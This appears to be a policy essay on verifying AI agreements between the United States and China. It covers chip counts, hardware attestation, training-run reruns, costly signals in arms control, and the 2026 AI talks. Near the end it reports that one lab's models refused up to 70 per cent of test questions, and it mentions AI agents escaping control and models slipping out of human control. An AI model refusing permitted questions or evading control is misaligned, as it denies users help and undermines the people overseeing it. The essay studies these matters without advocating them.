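Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and need bulky cooling equipment. A government can look for them by satellite without asking permission. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably pick out sites with the equivalent of at least 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and do much worse with smaller sites. Their figure rests on one public study, so intelligence agencies may do better. Satellite pictures reveal little about the work inside, and often cannot show whether it involves AI.

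Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Each country would declare its AI data centres and the number of chips in each. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and check a random sample against a register. Cameras and guards at the exits would then show whether any chips left. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. This would reveal the size and location of a country's data centres but nothing about its models or code. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar exposure when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

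Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think many of the others are traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Even when inspectors knew who owned the chips, they would still have to find them. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15 per cent of the total. Large-scale smuggling is already undermining American export controls, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

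Chips could also help to prove their location. A server at a known place sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. The exchange reveals only the chip's rough location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a worldwide network of such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The method works only if nobody can extract the secret key that each chip uses to identify itself.

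### Watching what the chips do

The most detailed evidence could come from the chips. A chip with the right security features could sign a certificate stating which program and data produced a given model. A related technique, Confidential Computing, lets two parties restrict their data to use by a program that both have examined. The hardware runs the program and releases only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this by running confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined.

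In principle this would prove a great deal while revealing very little, but both governments would have to trust whoever designed and made the chips. Experience with such features is not encouraging. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its competitor AMD's versions in 2024. Manufacturers often cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, so the chips may have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

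Separate devices avoid some of these problems. Engineers can fit them to existing chips and keep them simple, and both governments can take random samples apart to look for hidden functions. Power sensors show how hard the chips are working but little about what they are doing, so they reveal few secrets and leave a wide margin of error. Taps on network cables would show much more, so someone would have to analyse the data without letting the inspectors read it.

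*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check rules on AI without revealing secrets, using a device placed where a data centre connects to the outside world. The device would turn each batch of traffic into a short digital fingerprint, from which nobody could work out the contents, and send only the fingerprints to the inspectors. The company would keep the original data. Inspectors could later choose fingerprints at random and require the company to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the company had changed the data, it would no longer match the fingerprint. An optical splitter would give the company a copy of everything the device sent, so it could confirm that no secrets were leaving.

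This is still a design. A software simulation of part of it ran at about 39 megabits a second, far slower than the 100 gigabits a second that a typical data-centre link carries. Other researchers have built similar equipment that works at that higher speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They also found that some information could still get out unnoticed, and they assume that somebody else has physically secured the building.

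Inspectors could limit what the chips can do together instead of watching the work. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables and network equipment but no code. The limits would also block some harmless work, such as producing video, and new training methods might make them useless.

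### One declared training run

Suppose two countries agree that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations must pass safety tests before release. A company declares that it will train a model for 60 days on 20,000 of the 25,000 chips in a data centre. Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. These numbers are illustrative.

Inspectors have already counted the 25,000 chips, and cameras show that none has left. The declared run will use 20,000 chips around the clock for 60 days, or 28.8 million chip-hours. That comes to about 4.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, so the model needs testing.

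During the run, the company saves a snapshot of the model about every nine minutes, or 10,000 in all. It gives the inspectors a fingerprint of each, so they can detect any later changes to the snapshots. It also records its training data and the order in which it uses the data. A random process that the company does not control sets the order, which makes a false record much harder to construct.

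Afterwards the inspectors choose 60 of the nine-minute intervals at random and rerun them at a secure computing centre. The inspectors provide and operate the machines, while the company guards the building and controls what leaves it. For each interval, the machines load the first snapshot, repeat the declared training and compare the result with the next snapshot. If a fraction f of the intervals is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^k. If 5 per cent are false, 60 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If 1 per cent are false, the chance falls to about 45 per cent, and the inspectors need 300 checks for a 95 per cent chance. The 60 checks take about 173,000 chip-hours, or a week on 1,000 chips.

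The rerun may not match exactly even if the company is honest, because chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next. Inspectors have to allow for small rounding differences while still catching real discrepancies. Software can reduce the problem. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released code that makes a large model's calculations repeat exactly, and Cankaya and colleagues take this as a sign that exact repetition is practical at scale.

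The inspectors also have to account for the rest of the data centre's computing time. Its 25,000 chips could have worked for 36 million chip-hours in 60 days. Training took 28.8 million, and the company says that serving customers took 5.4 million and that chips stood idle for another million. The remaining 0.8 million would be enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, well below the limit. But if the power sensors used to check these figures are accurate only to within 5 per cent, the uncertainty is 1.8 million chip-hours, or 2.6 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is tolerable at one site, but if a country has 20 such sites and all the errors go the same way, the total is about five times the limit. Countries with more chips therefore need more precise monitoring.

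Finally, the secure centre runs the safety tests on the finished model and reports only whether it passed. The tested model's fingerprint must match that of the model the company releases. The inspectors then know how many chips the company has, how long it trained the model and whether the model passed, without having seen the company's weights, code or users' data.

Checking rules this way depends heavily on the secure centre. Baker and colleagues list building one among the tasks still to do, and Scher and Thiergart call a computing centre that both sides trust "a tall order". Researchers also do not yet have reliable tests for many important properties of a model.

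### What people can reveal

Training a frontier model takes many people, and a government that broke an agreement would need silence from most of those who knew. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 credited 287 contributors, Meta's report on Llama 3 credited 529, and Google's on Gemini credited 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees privately read some of their employer's declarations and meet inspectors regularly in person. Rewards and anonymity could encourage them to report violations. Inspectors could also interview staff, asking only agreed questions so that the answers do not reveal too much.

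Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology, and they can expose both violations and attempts to defeat the technical checks. It is hard to say how well they would work, because a government can restrict secret work to a small, loyal group. Honest colleagues may know nothing about it, as most Soviet biologists knew nothing about their country's weapons programme. Baker and colleagues expect these methods to become less effective as AI takes over more of the engineering.

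Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other government's cooperation. But their findings are hard to share because disclosing them can reveal sources and methods, and a country without a strong agency has to rely on another country's word.

### How soon the methods could be ready

Scher and Thiergart gave most of the estimates in the table, assuming strong political support. The figure for security inside AI chips is an earlier estimate that Ansari repeats.

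| Method | When it could be ready | What still requires trust |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Now, for large sites | The analysts who interpret them |
| Declarations, chip counts and inspections | Almost at once, if governments grant access | That the first count was complete, and that inspectors do not spy |
| Location signals | 2–4 years | The secret key in each chip |
| Secure processors fitted beside existing chips | 1–2 years to develop, and about another year to make and install | The processor and its tamper-proof case |
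| Security inside AI chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become widespread | The chip's designer and manufacturer |
| Network taps, power sensors and reruns | No firm date, because of unsolved technical problems | The devices and the secure computing centre |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Soon, with little preparation | That employees know the facts and dare to report them |
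| National intelligence | Now | The agency that makes the accusation |

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. If chipmakers had started work when the paper appeared in April 2026, security inside AI chips would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. By then, companies will have released several generations of models, and advanced chipmaking may have spread to more countries, which would make new chips harder to track.

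Ansari also argues that inspectors only need equipment that shows when somebody has tampered with it, like the seals on nuclear material. That standard is easier to meet than making tampering impossible, and it is probably the right one for an agreement whose members can respond to a violation before it does much harm.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

American and Soviet inspectors mostly dealt with large objects that changed slowly, such as missiles. But an operator can use the same AI chip to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a prohibited model in the afternoon, much as the nuclear plants described in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report could be switched to making bombs.

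In other ways AI should be easier to control than nuclear technology, because inspectors would have fewer suppliers to watch. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each type of equipment on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods, whereas one to three companies control many of the steps in making AI chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

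A bomb always needs roughly the same amount of uranium, but the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls as software improves. If it halves every year, a model that once needed 10²⁵ calculations will need about 1.3 × 10²⁴ after three years, and a company could train it in the same time with 1,250 chips instead of 10,000. The agreement would have to lower its limit to stay as strict, and inspectors would have to find sites an eighth as large. Belfield's comparison assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on more computing power. Belfield accepts that the comparison would be much weaker if software improved quickly or if companies could train models across many separate sites.

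Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a dangerous ability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models and gain time to prepare defences before others catch up.

### Whether the trade-off can be loosened

The transparency–security trade-off may be milder for AI, because one computer can check another's work and output only a one-word result, so nobody has to see the work itself. The scanner that measured Soviet missiles through their canisters did something similar, but only for one feature of one weapon. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually act as inspectors, following up anything suspicious as a person would, and then have their memories wiped. If such methods worked, military AI could move out of the "dead zone" in which arms agreements almost never succeed.

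Privacy-preserving checks do little to reveal undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, verification is most likely to fail in the search for hidden chips. They cannot rule out a government concealing a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, which could be large enough for the 20,000-chip training run in the example. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, a paper from September 2026, also treats undeclared facilities as a critical challenge.

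The checks themselves also need some secrecy. If inspectors publish their methods, both governments can examine them for hidden functions, but anyone trying to cheat can study them too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that such work could guide evaders. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors publish some methods and keep others secret.

A complete halt would be easier to verify than a partial limit. Chips that draw no power are not training anything, and a power meter can show this without revealing what the chips did before. But a halt would stop useful work, and inspectors would still have to search for hidden chips. Partial limits let useful work continue, but checking them requires most of the verification technology that does not yet exist.

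*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks. For now, governments could most credibly check rules about very large data centres that their owners have declared, using chip counts, power readings and inspections. Such rules could be worth having even if they might miss a small secret project, as long as that project could not gain a decisive lead before the other side discovered it.

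## Whether trust must precede agreement or can grow from it

If inspectors can check only part of an agreement, each government has to guess about the rest and will sign only if it trusts the other side at least a little. People disagree about where that trust comes from.

Ronald Reagan said of East and West in Berlin in June 1987 that "we are armed because we mistrust each other", rather than the reverse. If he was right, a treaty between enemies leaves the cause of their arming in place. They will limit the weapons they do not much want and drop the limits when it suits them, which is roughly Trachtenberg's case against arms control. The other view is that governments can build trust by taking small risks and seeing whether the rival takes advantage. Stimson believed something like this in 1945 but could not explain how it would work. Reagan himself signed the INF Treaty with the Soviet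 Union six months after the Berlin speech, despite the mistrust he had described.

### What makes a gesture convincing

The political scientist Andrew Kydd defined trust as a belief about what the other side prefers. His paper *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and his later book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) explain how trust can grow. Peaceful words do little to build it, because a government that planned to cheat would use the same words. To be believed by its rival, a government needs to send a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating.

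A gesture does not show that a state is sincere just because it requires a large sacrifice. In the assurance game described earlier, a sincere state gains 2 if its gesture persuades the rival to hold back, because its payoff rises from 2 to 4. A hostile state with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma also gains 2, by racing while the rival holds back. If the gesture reduced both states' payoffs equally, a hostile state would make it whenever a sincere one would. The gesture therefore has to hurt the hostile state more. For example, any state that pulls its tanks back from a border loses some security, but one that planned to invade also has to give up its invasion.

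Suppose a gesture of size s costs a sincere state s and a hostile one 3s.

| Size of gesture | Sincere state's net gain | Hostile state's net gain | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Nothing, since either would make it |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | That the sender is sincere |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | −5.5 | Nothing, since neither would make it |

The hostile state won't make the gesture if its size exceeds 2/3, and the sincere state won't if it exceeds 2. A gesture between those limits is useful because only the sincere state will make it. The reasoning in Kydd's own model is similar, but the model is more elaborate, and its gesture is a first, smaller round of the game, followed by a larger one.

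The limits depend on how likely the sender thinks the rival is to respond. If it sees only an even chance, its expected gain falls from 2 to 1, and the limits fall to 1/3 and 1. Only a sincere state would then make a gesture of 0.5. But a rival that thinks the sender is confident will apply the higher limits and dismiss the gesture as a bluff. If both governments are frightened, each could keep making sincere offers that the other does not believe.

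Real gestures seldom distinguish sincere states from hostile ones so clearly. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is sincere at 30 per cent. If a sincere rival would make a certain gesture 80 per cent of the time and a hostile one 20 per cent, the gesture raises the estimate to 63 per cent. If a hostile rival would make the gesture 70 per cent of the time, the estimate rises only to 33 per cent.

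Evan Montgomery objects in *Breaking Out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) that a gesture large enough to reveal a state's motives will usually leave that state dangerously exposed, so states rarely make one. This is a serious problem for a country whose neighbour could overrun it, but a state with a secure nuclear arsenal can give up thousands of tanks without inviting conquest.

### Osgood's plan

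The American psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a practical method decades earlier, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side would begin alone, with a small concession that the other could check. It would announce the step in advance, explain that the aim was to reduce tension, and carry it out on schedule whether or not the other side had promised anything. It would invite a response without specifying one, and keep taking such steps for a while if none came.

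Osgood wanted the initiator to keep its nuclear deterrent and answer any attempt to exploit its restraint with a limited response, then return to conciliation. If the rival reciprocated, the conciliatory steps would become larger.

Osgood and Kydd seem to disagree about small steps. Osgood recommends starting with them because they are safe, but by Kydd's reasoning a hostile state could easily copy them. A long series of small steps might solve this problem. With the numbers above, a hostile state loses 0.3 on each step of 0.1, so it would lose 1.8 after six steps, which is less than the 2 it hopes to win, but 2.1 after seven. If the rival withholds its own large concession until after the seventh step, a hostile state no longer gains by bluffing, while a sincere state has lost only 0.7 and could have stopped at any point. (This leaves out anything the hostile state gains from small concessions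 along the way.) The rival has to be patient, as do the voters and generals on both sides.

### Kennedy's test pause of 1963

Pauses in nuclear testing had a poor reputation by 1963. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and within two months had exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested. Kennedy later accused it of preparing the tests in secret while its diplomats negotiated. The Soviet Union did not break a binding promise, since Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume at the end of 1959. But the episode still supports sceptics, because a hostile state gives up little by stopping tests if it can prepare the next series in the meantime.

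On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He also asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes to the Soviet Union. The Soviet press printed the speech in full. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and on 5 August they and Britain signed the treaty banning all but underground tests. In October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

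The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) and considered it a fair test of ideas like Osgood's. Each side made small moves, the other answered, and tension fell. But Etzioni pointed out that some of the moves required little sacrifice. The United States had just finished a large series of tests and needed time to study the results. Khrushchev responded that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers, which it was probably going to phase out anyway.

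There are other explanations for the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months before Kennedy's speech. Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China, which opposed a test ban, and had less reason to avoid offending it. He had also agreed to receive American and British negotiators before the speech, and Kennedy announced those talks alongside the pause. The pause therefore did not start the negotiations, although it may have made them easier.

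The 1963 test ban treaty needed little trust, because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its territory. It did not create much trust either, since both sides kept testing underground and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade building missiles. The case shows that conciliatory steps can help two governments reach an agreement they already want, but it is weak evidence that the steps changed what either government thought of the other.

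### Gorbachev's pause and troop cuts

Gorbachev's nuclear test moratorium of 1985–87 began on the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Reagan's officials called it propaganda and said that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests. By Kydd's standard they had reason to doubt it at first, because a hostile government could have stopped for a few months and resumed when it liked. The moratorium became a greater sacrifice as Gorbachev repeatedly extended it while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. But Reagan never joined in, so the moratorium failed as an attempt to use Osgood's method with him, though it had some effect on Congress.

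The troop cuts were much harder to imitate. At the United Nations on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would reduce its armed forces by 500,000 within two years. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. It would also withdraw units that specialized in crossing rivers under fire, which an army needs mainly for an advance. A government planning to attack Western Europe would have wanted to keep these forces. The cuts also weakened Soviet control over its allies, which was a serious loss even for a government with defensive aims.

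Kydd treats the INF Treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the troop cuts as a series of costly signals that persuaded most Western leaders to trust the Soviet Union more. The order of events fits this account fairly well, since an agreement with inspections came first and greater trust followed. Reagan signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 while repeating the proverb "trust, but verify". When he was asked in Moscow the following May about having called the Soviet Union an evil empire, he said he had been talking about another time.

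Other officials took longer to be convinced. In January 1989, six weeks after Gorbachev announced the troop cuts, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, warned on television that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance. Many doubters changed their minds only when the Soviet Union let its allies' governments fall that autumn. Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), finds that Reagan relied heavily on personal impressions of Gorbachev, while intelligence analysts concentrated on Soviet weapons. If so, a gesture that convinces a president may not convince the president's advisers.

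The main rival explanation is economic. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the competition. Cuts forced by a lack of money do not reveal a government's motives. This weakens Kydd's account but does not refute it, because a poor and hostile government could have saved money by cutting something other than its best attacking units. The economic explanation better accounts for why Gorbachev made cuts, while Kydd's better accounts for why these particular cuts reassured people.

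### From the 2024 statement to the incident channel

The United States and China are at a much earlier stage with AI. Their officials held one meeting on it in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required them to give up almost nothing, because neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, and neither could check what the other built into its command system. A hostile state would have agreed too, but the agreement did show that Beijing was willing to discuss a nuclear question four months after suspending arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

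At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start new talks on AI safety, but this committed neither side to anything beyond meeting. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former American officials thought such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible reason for Washington to talk, but it also gives Beijing a reason to disclose little.

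The talks continued even after the United States accused Chinese companies on 8 September of copying AI models. On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI between the two men and placed it within the existing trade talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). China's attendance so soon after the accusation suggests that Beijing valued the meeting. But the agenda also included tariffs, which gave China a strong reason to attend whatever it thought of the discussion on AI.

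A recent scare may have added urgency to the US-China talks on AI. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a column on a Chinese technology site, describes a CNN story of 18 September about an incident that spring, during the US-Iran conflict. An AI chatbot used by American military analysts wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the military report and rejected it. The column links the incident to the talks because the dates are close, but neither government has done so, and they had already agreed in May to discuss AI.

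The results came out on 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two points, so both governments publicly accepted them.

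The United States and China seem to have differed over a smaller matter, the technology's name. According to the American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two leaders also agreed to call it "super intelligence". Xinhua still calls it artificial intelligence in its English reports. The name hardly matters, but it is the only part of the agreement that the public can check by reading the news.

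### Who would answer, and what would count as an incident

Bessent has led for the United States and He Lifeng for China, but neither government has publicly said which office would staff the incident channel. According to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026), a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman referred the question to "the competent department", which she did not name.

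The trigger for an alert is just as unclear. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the fact sheet did not define an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Bessent has also spoken of AI agents that escape control, according to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). The columnist at 虎嗅网 thinks the real dispute is over who decides whether a threat is serious, since China would not want Washington to set the threshold alone. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain what would happen after an alert.

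The cargo ship case shows why the definition matters. Bessent wants each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. An American model made the mistake about the ship, but warning Beijing would have meant admitting that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese vessel because of it, and revealing how the US military used chatbots. A government in that position would be tempted to decide that no serious incident had occurred.

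Sceptics can also point to existing lines of communication between the United States and China. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Berkowitz notes that some have compared the AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but the 1963 agreement on that line specified the cable's route, a backup radio link and the equipment at each end.

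Supporters can answer that the 1963 hotline also began without a list of triggers. The two superpowers added one in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. They also agreed to give notice of certain missile launches. A channel can be useful before its users trust each other, because neither wants a war by mistake. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing should get into the habit of talking before they need to. This is the best argument for the channel, but it depends on officials using the channel regularly, and nobody has publicly reported a test call.

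### What happened in Shenzhen

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the November dialogue in Shenzhen to cover methods of testing models. In a longer version of the report on ChinaTechNews.com, he said this meant exchanging best practices for evaluating advanced models before their release. Such an exchange would have been riskier than the earlier steps, because a rival can learn from a good test which abilities a government fears most.

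On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. The H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip China could still buy under licence. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China tried to build its own supply.

These acts are more informative than the friendly statements because they cost money. American companies lose sales under the restrictions, so the rules are good evidence that Washington highly values staying ahead. China's small orders suggest that it expects the competition to last and does not want to depend on its rival. Neither act proves hostile intent, since a government that wanted joint restraint but doubted it would happen might do the same.

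Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Xinhua reported no agreement on AI.

The American account went further. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the rule. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first would apply to a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump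 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the rule would work.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) describes a wider agreement between the leaders to set basic limits for AI safety, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview supports this. On the same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

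It is also doubtful that the promised November round took place as a separate meeting. Xinhua did not report one, and Bessent did not mention one when he listed the trip's achievements. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the round. Neither government has announced the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected.

The best-supported conclusion is that both leaders said they wanted humans to control AI. The only evidence for the military understanding is Bessent's account. Even if Xi agreed to it, it had the same weakness as the 2024 statement, because neither army had to give up anything it was known to want, and nobody outside a command post can see who made a decision. It could become more useful if the two governments wrote down which decisions it covers and trained their officers to follow it.

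Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who is more hopeful. He suggested that the two countries might begin with something easy, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. This resembles Osgood's approach, but it may not carry over to AI. China can buy American soybeans without becoming any weaker, so the purchases are little evidence of whether it would hold back a powerful model.

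Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. That kind of trust could end when either man leaves power. It also has little influence on the officials who write chip rules. That may be why analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the improved relations. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already set a limit on the talks, writing in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

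### The Qiushi essay

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay described signs that the most advanced models were already slipping out of human control, and said that rapidly self-improving AI could endanger the human species. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought no Chinese publication of comparable authority had previously used such strong language about the danger.

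The essay gave Washington little evidence that China was sincere, because even a hostile government might have published it. China is behind in the most advanced chips and would benefit if fear of AI slowed the United States down. But *Qiushi* is written mainly for party officials, and a government that wanted them to race without hesitation would have little reason to tell them that winning could be fatal. The essay is therefore better evidence of what the party wants its own members to believe than anything Xi said to Trump.

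If Chinese leaders have come to share the essay's view, they have more reason to prefer joint restraint. One essay does not establish that they have, and China's AI spending shows no sign of it so far.

### Testing a competitor's models

Rival companies have gone further than the two governments in one respect. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, relaxing some of their usual safeguards to allow this, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models made fewer factual mistakes in one set of tests, but only because they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions.

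Each company took a real risk by giving a competitor the chance to embarrass it, and a company that knew its models were unusually unsafe would have risked more. The exercise therefore meets Kydd's standard better than any step in the talks between Washington and Beijing. But customers could already use these models, so each company could have learned most of what the exercise revealed about its rival by buying access.

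The two companies did not need to trust each other in general. A few weeks before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken the terms of use while preparing to launch a new model, but it said it would still allow access for safety testing. The companies could keep that cooperation separate from their quarrel partly because they operate under the same courts and many of their staff know each other, advantages that the American and Chinese governments lack.

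Companies would send a much stronger signal by testing each other's models before release. The testers would learn how far ahead the developer was and might find a dangerous ability it had missed. The developer would have to accept that a rival could delay its product or copy an idea, so a company that meant to cut corners would be unlikely to agree.
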